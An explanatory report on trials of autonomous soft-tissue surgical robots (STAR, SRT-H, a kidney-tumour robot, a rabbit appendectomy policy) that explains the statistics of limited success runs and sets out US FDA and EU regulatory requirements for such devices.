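Designers who cannot write down what a learned controller should do depend heavily on trials, in which the robot operates on an animal, an organ or an artificial organ and researchers record what happens. Published trials of autonomous surgery on soft tissue have mostly gone well, but many involved fewer than ten animals or organs, and people helped the robots more than you would expect from the headlines.

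### Sewing a pig's bowel

In 2022, a team from Johns Hopkins University reported using the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew together two ends of bowel in live pigs, through small openings in the abdomen. This is hard because the bowel is soft and moves, and a gap between stitches can leak. According to the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, STAR operated on four animals. Its stitches were more consistent than expert surgeons' in spacing and in how much tissue each one caught.

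STAR followed rules that its engineers had written. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, STAR used an endoscope (a camera on a tube) that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light, and it planned its stitches using near-infrared markers on the tissue. The trial is good evidence that a robot can do delicate work on living soft tissue, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an ordinary operating room, where nobody has marked the tissue.

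### Clipping and cutting around a gallbladder

The same laboratory later tried a learned policy. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. The laboratory had previously taught the robot three tasks that took a few seconds each, according to The Robot Report. The gallbladder work took minutes and had 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing the second clip on a tube.

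The team trained two neural networks on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig tissues ex vivo (outside the animal's body). Every three seconds, one network uses recent endoscope images to choose an instruction in ordinary language, either the next step or a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The other network turns the instruction into movements.

The robot completed every step on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, correcting mistakes it made along the way. Axel Krieger, who leads the laboratory, told Science Friday that if the clip applier does not catch the artery properly on the first try, for example, the robot detects this and tries again.

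Kim and colleagues describe the robot as working without human intervention, meaning that nobody corrected it. It did pause for people to load new clips and swap its tools, which is normally a nurse's job. The robot performed only the clipping and cutting, although some press reports called the work a full operation. The organs did not bleed, so the trial could not show whether the robot would notice its mistakes when blood covered the duct.

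### Removing tumours from artificial kidneys

Surgeons often treat early kidney cancer with a partial nephrectomy, which removes the tumour and a thin layer of healthy tissue around it but leaves the rest of the kidney. They try not to cut into the tumour, because doing so may leave cancer cells behind. Such a cut often goes unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

The hardest cuts are those underneath the tumour, where healthy tissue hides it. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, trained a neural network to work out the tumour's position from a depth camera's view of the kidney's surface. They trained it on simulated kidneys that had been cut and stretched to varying degrees. After every cut, the robot takes a new image and plans again. One arm cuts with an electrically heated needle while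 the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper.

The robot operated on eight phantoms made of hydrogel, a soft, water-based material. The team had moulded them from the scans of four patients, two for each patient. The robot made 77 cuts, and none entered a tumour. It aimed for a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue, and the layer averaged 6.4 millimetres.

The team also tested a version that took only one image, at the start, and assumed that the tumour would keep its shape. It failed on all four of its phantoms. It cut into three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation when the robot's two tools came too close together. This contrast is probably the study's most useful result, since it shows that taking new images during the operation mattered and that the task was hard enough for a plausible robot to fail.

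A supervisor had to approve every cutting plan before the robot moved, and asked for a new plan 20 times, usually because the robot had misjudged which parts of the image were kidney. The gripper also lost its hold three times on one patient's phantoms, and someone reattached it by hand. Only two of the eight operations needed neither a new plan nor a reattachment, and another needed eight new plans. Kilmer and colleagues accurately call the system supervised. The robot and its supervisor produced the result together, and nobody knows how many tumours the robot would have cut into if the supervisor had approved every plan.

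The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that runs the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme, helped fund the study. It also funded *SurgVIL* (2026), which trains surgical robots on openly available videos of operations.

### Later work in animals and people

In September 2026, a learned policy cut tissue in live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits. They trained the policy on 849 of these recordings, then let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits.

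In three rabbits, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electric current while the surgeon's hands were off the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a software limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot as the surgeon was handing over control, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon had placed the instruments and pressed a key to give the policy the current phase of the operation. The team had built a network to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. So the robot made the movements, but a person still decided when to switch from lifting to cutting.

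In other work on live animals, robots have done less. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that managed the surgeon's view during two kidney removals, while people did all the cutting. Humanoid robots from the University of California San Diego have taken part in gallbladder removals, but according to the American College of Surgeons, people were controlling them remotely, so this achievement in robot hardware provides no evidence about autonomy.

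The AquaBeam robot already performs one kind of autonomous soft-tissue surgery on patients. It removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a plan the surgeon has drawn. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes it as the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously and rates it at level 2 autonomy. Because the surgeon sets the plan and the task is narrow, AquaBeam's record in patients is weak evidence of how a robot would perform if it had to decide where to cut.

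### What counts as a success?

Most of these trials report a success rate, which is easy to measure and understand. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* points out that it does not measure how the robot did the task. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of other measurements, which makes the trials hard to compare. A funder such as ARPA-H could help by requiring the teams it funds to report the same set.

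Accuracy can be measured as an average or a worst case, and in cancer surgery the worst case usually matters more. The kidney robot left an average of 6.4 millimetres of healthy tissue around the tumour, but only 2.2 millimetres on average at the closest point in each operation. A surgeon who operated on four of the phantoms left 0.6 millimetres at the closest point. All of these operations counted as successes, so the success rates don't show that the surgeon came within a millimetre of the tumour each time.

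Force matters because a robot can tear tissue without cutting it, but force is hard to measure inside a body, so Yee and colleagues measured it indirectly. Each instrument enters the abdomen through a short tube called a trocar, and its shaft drifts from the trocar's centre if the robot pushes too hard. In the live rabbits, the drift never exceeded 0.84 millimetres while the policy was in control, well below the 5 millimetres at which the robot would have stopped. This is reassuring about the abdominal wall, but a gentle pull in the wrong direction could still damage a small blood vessel.

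SRT-H was about 41% slower than a surgeon, which might not matter much to a patient. Speed matters more in kidney surgery, because surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply before they cut out the tumour. The kidney-surgery robot took 12 minutes on average, and the surgeon took less than 4. The robot also removed more than twice as much kidney, partly because the team had told it to leave a generous margin. A patient could have the whole tumour out and still lose kidney function because of the longer clamping and the removal of extra tissue.

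Researchers should also record how often people intervene and who those people are. In the two kidney removals with an assistant robot, the robot worked without intervention 90.8% of the time for an expert surgeon and 76.6% of the time for a less experienced one. Each surgeon did only one operation, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But a person's skill plausibly affects how much help a robot needs, and if it does, the intervention rate depends on the person as well as the robot.

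SRT-H's self-corrections are harder to score. A robot that never needed to recover from a mistake in testing might be helpless when something went wrong, but each correction also means that the robot had got into a position it needed to correct. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the network chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot still finished every procedure, presumably because it could try again a few seconds later. A robot can retry a clip that has not yet closed, but it cannot undo a cut into a tumour, which is why Kilmer and colleagues had a person check each plan before the robot carried it out. A trial report should list the corrections and how close the robot came to causing harm each time.

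A robot can score well on one measure and still be unsafe or fail at its task. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their policy in simulations, partly by how often each pushed too hard on the trocar. A policy that does nothing never pushes too hard, and one of the safest versions by this measure never closed its jaws on the tissue. They therefore chose the version that most often reached the appendix and gripped it without pushing too hard. Versions that matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely could also be more dangerous. As the researchers let more of one network adapt to the recordings, its error on unseen recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which it pushed too hard rose from 6% to 69%.

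Smooth movement is another doubtful measure of a robot's skill. SRT-H's movements were shorter and smoother than an expert surgeon's, which would be a sign of skill in a trainee. Nagy and Haidegger argue that measures such as distance travelled and jerkiness do not mean the same thing for a machine, since a robot can move smoothly to the wrong place.

A perfect score may also mean that the test was easy. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested a policy that steers an endoscope, and it succeeded in all 21 attempts. An experienced person controlling the robot remotely also succeeded every time, as did a novice. The trial showed that the policy was better than a comparison policy, which succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts, but it could not show whether the policy was as good as an expert on a task that experts find difficult.

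### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose a robot's true failure rate is *p*, so that each operation has a probability 1 − *p* of going well. If the operations are independent, the probability that *n* of them all go well is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A high failure rate makes a long run of successes unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit, which is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

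*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule overstates the limit when *n* is small. For eight trials it gives 37.5%, while the exact figure is about 31%.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
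| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Eight successes out of eight are therefore compatible with a robot that fails in almost a third of operations, though they don't show that such a high rate is likely. A robot that failed in one operation out of five would still have about a one in six chance of getting through eight without a failure, and its record would then be identical to that of a much better robot.

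Eight seems enough to justify moving from hydrogel kidneys to live pigs, where a failure would be informative and a surgeon could take over, but it is not enough to show that the robot is as good as a surgeon. Kilmer and colleagues cite a 5.5% rate at which surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut. Ruling out a higher rate for the robot would take 53 operations without a failure, on real patients or something very like them.

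Showing that injuries are rare takes many more trials. The imaginary clip robot described earlier was supposed to cause harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. To support this, its manufacturer would need 2,995 trials with no harm, or more than 4,700 if one patient were harmed. At 12 minutes each, 2,995 operations on artificial kidneys would take about 600 hours, which is tedious but possible, whereas few people would accept killing 2,995 pigs for the same purpose.

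Counting cuts or steps instead of whole operations gives a more precise failure rate for each part, but it doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole operation. The kidney robot made 77 successful cuts in eight operations, which gives an upper limit of 3.8% per cut, compared with 31% per operation. An operation involves nearly ten cuts and fails if any one of them does. If each cut had a 3.8% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in an operation would be 31%, the same limit that the eight operations give. The same reasoning applies to SRT-H's 136 successful steps.

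### Why even these limits are optimistic

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the patients the robot will treat, and that the robot doesn't change. None of these assumptions holds very well in surgery.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of success or failure. The eight artificial kidneys were based on scans of only four patients, and Kilmer and colleagues warn that two phantoms with the same shape should not count as separate cases. If the eight amounted to four trials, the upper limit would be 53%. The endoscope policy made several attempts on the same specimen, and the robot operated on all four rabbits on a single day. STAR, SRT-H and the kidney robot also came from the same laboratory, whose engineers know how to set up a robot so that it works. A hospital with different lighting or a badly calibrated camera might have a series of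 failures for the same reason.

A bigger problem is that trials may not represent real surgery, which running more of them cannot correct. A thousand operations on hydrogel would not show how the kidney robot deals with bleeding, since hydrogel does not bleed. The rabbit study shows how suddenly new conditions can affect a system. The network that recognised phases had been trained on recordings of operations, but when the team ran it on the real robot with a rabbit cadaver, it jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. The researchers noticed this and had a surgeon identify the phases instead, but they might have missed a less obvious mismatch.

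If surgeons used the robot only on small, accessible tumours, its record would not apply to difficult ones. The blood-drawing robot can similarly raise its success rate by turning patients away. Surgeons' own records have the same problem. Nagy and Haidegger note that a beginner may have a lower patient death rate than an expert simply because the expert takes on sicker patients.

The assumption that the robot stays unchanged may be the most inconvenient one for manufacturers. A software update or a new camera can introduce a fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after either change. Yee and colleagues tested one policy on rabbit cadavers and then trained another from scratch for live rabbits. The two policies had the same design, but the first one's successes don't count as trials of the second.

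The kidney robot takes this further, because the team trains new networks for each patient from that patient's scan, so a slightly different robot would treat each patient. A trial can still be informative, but it would test the whole process of scanning the patient, training the networks and operating. That process would need to include a check for badly trained networks, and the trial would have to count the patients for whom the check failed.

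Statistics also cannot settle what counts as a failure. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure in the fourth rabbit to the arm's controller and not to the policy, which had not begun to act. This distinction is sensible for a researcher who wants to improve the policy, and it gives the policy three successes in three attempts. But a patient would be operated on by the whole robot, which succeeded in three of four attempts, with an upper limit of about 75% on its failure rate. Researchers should define failure before the trial starts, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason why one does not count.

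### Comparing robots with surgeons

Surgeons also make mistakes, so a robot's failure rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. In the kidney study, a surgeon operated on one phantom from each patient. Both the surgeon and the robot succeeded every time, so they can only be compared on other measurements, and their tasks differed. The surgeon used scissors and chose the margins freely, while the robot used a heated needle and aimed for margins of 6 millimetres. The robot's margins were more even, but one surgeon's results on artificial kidneys are weak evidence of how surgeons in general would perform.

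The SRT-H study compared its robot with one expert surgeon on the same tissues, with instruments modified to go through the motions of clipping and cutting without leaving a mark. Using the same tissues had the advantage of removing differences between organs, but the modified instruments meant that neither the robot nor the surgeon faced the consequences of a badly placed clip.

A randomised trial provides much stronger evidence. It assigns patients by chance to the robot or to a surgeon, so the two groups should be similar even in ways that nobody thought to measure. For a new robot, the aim would often be to show non-inferiority, meaning that the robot is not worse than surgeons by more than an agreed amount.

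Suppose surgeons leave tumour at the edge in 5.5% of patients, and doctors and patients agree to accept a robot that is worse by less than 3 percentage points (an invented margin). If the robot is actually as good as the surgeons, the standard formula, with the error rates such trials usually allow, gives about 900 patients in each group. That is large for a trial of a surgical device, but possible. For an injury that happens to 1 patient in 1,000, with a margin of 1 extra injury per 1,000 patients, each group would need nearly 16,000 patients. Randomised trials are therefore suited to common outcomes such as incomplete removal, bleeding or time in hospital, but they will rarely be large enough to show whether a robot causes more of the worst injuries.

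Non-inferiority trials also have a weakness that is a particular problem for autonomous robots. If supervisors step in whenever the robot is about to make a mistake, the two groups will have similar results because surgeons are preventing the bad outcomes in both. Such a trial would show that the robot is acceptable under supervision, but not that it could manage with less, though a manufacturer could easily present it that way. If trials reported every intervention, along with what the supervisor thought was about to happen, readers could at least see when this had occurred.

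### Smaller tasks, earlier evidence and simulated patients

Large trials are slow, so researchers try to learn more from each operation, for example by dividing it into sub-tasks and scoring each one. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a policy that moves an endoscope in response to spoken instructions, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. The policy succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It found and followed the tip of an instrument in 80% of attempts, and levelled the horizon in only half. The overall success rate was 85%, and the designers could not have identified the weaker tasks from that figure alone.

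Sub-task scores can make a robot look better than it is at the whole job. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested policies for managing the thread while a surgeon sewed. If such a policy succeeded on 92% of stitches (an invented figure), it would get through five in a row only about two-thirds of the time, assuming each stitch was independent of the others. In *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous suturing, a person resets the robot by hand after each failed task so that it can attempt the next one. This is a fair way to measure each task separately, but in a patient the robot would have to start the next stitch from wherever the last one had gone wrong, so at least some trials should run from beginning to end without a reset.

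Another approach uses Bayesian statistics to combine new trials with earlier evidence. The team starts with a range of plausible failure rates and updates it after each trial. If the team initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, eight successes give an upper limit of 28%, hardly better than before. If the robot had already completed 100 operations on phantoms without a failure, and each counted as much as an operation on a patient, the limit would fall to 2.7%. If each counted for a tenth as much, the limit would be 15%.

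The result then depends on how much weight phantom trials are given, which has to come from a judgement about biology and engineering because the formula doesn't supply it. The rabbit study gives some reason to set that weight low. Training first on cadavers improved the policy when the team used only a quarter of its recordings from live animals, but the advantage almost disappeared when it used all of them. This finding concerns training, not testing, but it suggests that a policy can learn only a limited amount about living tissue from dead tissue. A team that uses earlier evidence should publish its results with several different weights, including zero.

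Simulated cases are the cheapest, but they are useful only if designers have good reason to trust the simulator. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tried a newer kind of simulator, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. The researchers ran the SRT-H policy in it on three gallbladder tasks, three times each, and found almost the same success rate as on the real robot.

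Nine trials are too few to establish that the simulator is accurate. Even if it had predicted all nine outcomes correctly, by the same formula as before it could still be wrong in up to 28% of cases. When the video broke the laws of physics, the researchers also had to judge why, and they counted a failure only if they thought a poor action by the policy was responsible. Such a simulator could be very useful for identifying the worst of several policies, or for choosing which situations to test on real tissue. But it learned how tissue behaves from recordings, so it is likely to be least reliable about rare accidents, which real trials are also too few to measure.

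## What do regulators require before a robot may act alone?

Trials of a practical size cannot show that a robot's worst accidents are rare, so regulators must decide on incomplete evidence. In the United States, the evidence a manufacturer must supply depends on which of three legal routes its robot takes to market. Congress set up these routes for medical devices in general, most of which only have to work properly when a clinician uses them. A robot that acts alone also makes decisions a clinician would otherwise make.

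### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into three classes, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). It treats robotically assisted surgical devices as class II, according to the Federal Register's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015).

Most class II devices that need a review go through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that this route requires little or no testing on people.

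The De Novo route is for a new type of device with low to moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective under a set of controls. The FDA writes these controls into a regulation, and later devices of the same type that comply with the controls can use the 510(k) route.

Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective, not just that it is similar to another device.

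| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Usual evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | Comparison with the predicate, bench tests, software documents, sometimes clinical data | Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves the surgeon's camera |
| De Novo | A new type of device is safe and effective under specific controls | Bench, animal and often clinical tests | Virtual Incision's MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery |
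| Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective | Clinical trials | Sedasys, an automatic sedation system |

The Maestro and MIRA examples come from *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and other surgeons, in which premarket approval is also described as rare for surgical tools that use AI. Manufacturers have good reason to prefer the 510(k). The FDA takes about 90 days to review one and about 150 to review a De Novo request, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide. The larger saving probably comes from the trials manufacturers don't have to run.

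The controls for MIRA show what the FDA can require of a new type of device. According to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, the manufacturer must test the robot in animals and in patients representative of those it will treat. The manufacturer must also report the severity, cause and outcome of adverse events, and how often surgeons switched from small incisions to opening the abdomen.

MIRA moves only as its surgeon directs, but that last figure would be easy to adapt to an autonomous robot. The manufacturer could report how often a person took over and how often the robot refused to start. Without those two numbers, a success rate is hard to interpret, as the blood-drawing robot's results showed.

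### Why equivalence is a weak test

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes surgical robots as devices that let the surgeon control and move instruments through small incisions. The safety record of such a robot therefore reflects the performance of both the robot and its surgeons. Suppose the maker of the imaginary tissue cutter chose one of these robots as its predicate because both use the same arm. Thousands of earlier operations would be good evidence that the arm rarely breaks and that staff can sterilise it, but no evidence that the cutter's software can tell an artery from a strip of fat, because a surgeon made that distinction in all of those operations.

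The FDA can decide that autonomous cutting raises different questions of safety from cutting under a surgeon's control, and require the manufacturer to use a route other than 510(k). It would probably do so for a large jump in autonomy, but small steps are harder to police. The Maestro already moves a camera by itself, and it came through the 510(k) route. A later robot might also hold tissue out of the way, and the one after that might cut along a line the surgeon has drawn. Each would look much like the robot before it, but the last would have little in common with a camera holder.

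A series of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. For example, a robot might injure 1% of patients, and the tests for each successor might be too small to detect a 20% increase in that rate. After four generations the rate could be about 2.1% (1% × 1.2⁴), even though each successor had passed a comparison with its predecessor.

New uses of an old robot raise a similar problem. The FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a version of the da Vinci that works through a single incision, for a type of mastectomy that leaves the nipple in place. A patient-safety group petitioned the FDA to withdraw that use until long-term data show that the cancer does not return more often, and the FDA opened a public docket on the petition in February 2026 (congress.wiki, *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675*, 2026). This is the group's argument, not a finding, and the da Vinci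 SP is not autonomous. But a cancer may take years to return, and comparing two robots' hardware cannot show whether it will. Regulators would face the same difficulty with an autonomous robot that cuts out tumours.

The FDA can still ask for clinical data in a 510(k), and all three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found had such data. Equivalence is also a sensible test for the parts of a robot that really are equivalent to an older robot's, since repeating years of work on a familiar arm would delay a useful machine for no benefit. The weakness is in using the old robot's record as evidence about a decision that robot never made.

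Guzman and colleagues propose classifying digital surgery technologies by what they can do to the patient. Their high-risk group includes any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself, and they would require randomised trials and either a De Novo request or premarket approval for it. Irreversibility seems a better dividing line than level of autonomy, because a robot can reposition a badly aimed camera but cannot undo a severed duct. Their examples are less convincing, because they put MIRA in the high-risk group although a surgeon controls it, and they list semi-autonomous machines in both the moderate-risk and high-risk groups.

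### The draft guidance of September 2026

FDA guidance documents describe what the agency expects to see in a manufacturer's application. They are not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores one should expect questions. In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance for robotically assisted surgical devices. It appears to be the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) by Medmarc, which insures device manufacturers.

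*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main subjects of the 50-page draft. The FDA wants evidence about the system's stability and latency (the delay between a command and the robot's response), and about how accurately the robot controls the position and motion of its instruments. The draft also covers what the surgeon can see, software, wireless connections, cybersecurity and sterilisation, and it makes recommendations on clinical data, labelling and training.

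The FDA's draft does not cover autonomous robots. Medmarc explains that it covers software-controlled systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises, with the console in the same operating room as the patient. It also excludes some robotic catheters and robots that a surgeon operates from elsewhere. The FDA says parts of the draft may still be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated robots.

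The boundary between supervised and autonomous robots can be unclear. Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot plans and makes its own cuts, but a supervisor approves each plan. A manufacturer could argue that the draft covers such a robot because a practitioner supervises it, or that the draft doesn't cover it because it is autonomous. Most robots likely to reach hospitals in the next few years will have this mix of autonomy and supervision.

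Some of the tests would apply to an autonomous robot with little change. The cutter's arm has to go where the software sends it, whether or not a surgeon chose the destination. Other tests would have to measure something different. Latency in a surgeon-controlled robot is the delay between the surgeon's hand moving and the instrument responding, but the delay that matters most in the cutter is between the artery moving and the blade stopping. Training changes too, because a supervisor needs to learn when to distrust the robot as well as how to operate it. The list has no obvious place for the cutter's hardest problem, which is showing that it recognises the artery and detects when it has failed to.

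RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), which represents device manufacturers, sent a letter on 23 November asking for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance, according to a summary by Targeted News Service.

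AdvaMed has a reasonable point, since a robot that holds a camera should not need the same tests as one that cuts beside an artery. But its members would pay for those tests, so they have an interest in doing fewer. With flexible requirements, each manufacturer would measure something different, which would make robots as hard to compare as the published trials are. The questions about animals and simulation matter even more for autonomous robots than for the robots the draft covers, because makers of autonomous robots will want to use simulated operations as evidence about rare events.

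Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made guidance on surgical robots one of its priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even if the FDA finalized that guidance promptly, autonomous robots would still have no guidance of their own unless the agency widened the document's scope.

### The workshop of December 2026

On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on the robots it had left out. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to share their experience of such robots so that it could better evaluate their benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, including policy for robots still in development.

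The FDA has not published an outcome from the workshop, which produced no rule for manufacturers to follow and, judging by the announcement, was never meant to. Terminology was on the agenda, which suggests that the FDA has not settled what it means by an autonomous robot. It would have to do that before deciding how to test one.

Meanwhile, the FDA decides case by case. It authorized the Aletta, the blood-drawing robot, in August, a month before the draft guidance appeared. Medmarc reports that another federal agency, ARPA-H, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. In a separate discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) raised the idea of competency-based evaluation, which might eventually apply to robots.

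### Sedasys, a machine that gave sedation

An older case shows how the FDA handled a machine that took over a clinician's minute-to-minute decisions. Sedasys, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses it, so anaesthetists usually gave it. Sedasys was meant to let the examining doctor and a nurse give it without an anaesthetist.

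The machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, blood pressure and heart rhythm. It also checked whether the patient was conscious by prompting them, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. If the patient's oxygen fell or breathing slowed too much, the machine reduced or stopped the drug and supplied more oxygen. This was an early form of self-regulation, and stopping the drug was fairly safe because the patient would soon wake up.

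In a randomised trial of 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by a doctor and nurse. An FDA advisory panel voted eight to two in 2009 to recommend approval, but the FDA refused it in 2010. Its main concern was that people without training in anaesthesia would be giving propofol and might not be able to rescue a patient who became too deeply sedated. The trial could not fully resolve this concern because it had compared Sedasys with older drugs, not with an anaesthetist giving propofol.

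The company appealed, and the FDA granted premarket approval in May 2013 with conditions. Clinicians could use Sedasys only for light to moderate sedation during these two examinations, in adults who were healthy or mildly ill. They had to complete training, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. The company also had to study the machine's performance after it went on sale.

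These conditions show how a claim of competence can specify the circumstances in which it holds. They also show that the FDA was judging the machine, the staff and the available help together. The FDA might still have refused software that performed perfectly if nobody nearby could manage an obstructed airway.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales, not a safety recall. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than it could give. The requirement to have an anaesthesia professional available probably also reduced the savings, which were the main reason to buy the machine. Requiring expert backup can make an autonomous device safe enough to approve, but hospitals have little reason to use it if the backup costs nearly as much as doing the job by hand. The Aletta's terms may avoid this problem by letting one trained supervisor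 oversee up to three machines.

### Three European laws

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. If the robot passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the Union. The robot's intended use partly determines which law applies.

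| Law | Robots it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Robots with a medical purpose, such as surgery or rehabilitation | Applies now; some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply |
| AI Act (2024) | Among others, medical robots that use AI and need a notified body | In force; the high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028 |
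| Machinery Regulation (2023) | Hospital delivery robots and other machines without a medical purpose | Applies from 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until then |

The Medical Device Regulation has four main classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Surgical robots usually fall into IIb or III, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers. Autonomy could push a robot into class III, because one classification rule puts a treatment device there if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. It clearly covers an insulin pump that sets its own dose, and arguably a robot that recognises a tumour and decides where to cut, although the robot's manufacturer might object that finding a tumour someone has already diagnosed is not diagnosis.

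The class matters because manufacturers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation. They can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device instead, but the European test of equivalence is stricter than the American one. It requires the two devices to be similar technically, biologically and clinically, and the technical comparison expressly includes their software algorithms. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to show that a robot with a learned policy is equivalent to one that a surgeon steers.

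Manufacturers also have to weigh benefits against risks relative to the state of the art, which for most surgery is a human surgeon. The Johner Institute points out that if a robot could stop sudden bleeding faster and more accurately than a person, its manufacturer might have to justify a decision to keep a person in the loop as well as a decision to leave one out. This is mostly hypothetical for now, since no robot has shown such an advantage in patients. Still, requiring human approval is not automatically safer, particularly when waiting for it delays treatment.

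The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices with AI in class IIa or above. Manufacturers must manage the quality of their training data, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and stop it in a safe state, so the robot must be designed with such a state.

These high-risk duties were due to begin for medical devices in August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for separate uses such as screening job applicants. A surgical robot with a learned policy that goes on sale in 2027 will therefore need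 to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation but not yet the high-risk part of the AI Act. The duties may not apply directly to medical devices even in 2028, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these devices out of the group of products that the duties cover directly.

A robot that carries linen or medicines around a hospital has no medical purpose, so its manufacturer follows the Machinery Regulation, which has specific requirements for autonomous mobile machines. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed area or detect people and obstacles that it could hit, and a supervisor must be able to receive information from it and stop it remotely. If its control system keeps learning, the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. These requirements are meant to prevent injury, so a robot can meet them even if it stops at every open door and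 fails to make its deliveries.

Some robots are both medical devices and machines. The Johner Institute advises that these need a further risk assessment and a separate CE assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The Medical Device Regulation itself requires only that they also meet the machinery requirements that are more specific than its own. Manufacturers can reduce the overlap by dividing a system into several products, such as a robot arm sold as a medical device and a supply cart sold as a machine. Someone still has to check the risks of using the products together, such as the cart hitting the arm.

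### What the technical standards add

Laws set broad requirements, such as reducing risks as far as possible. Technical standards turn some of these into specific tests and limits. Manufacturers can usually show that a robot is safe in other ways, but following an accepted standard is easier than persuading an assessor that a new method is just as good.

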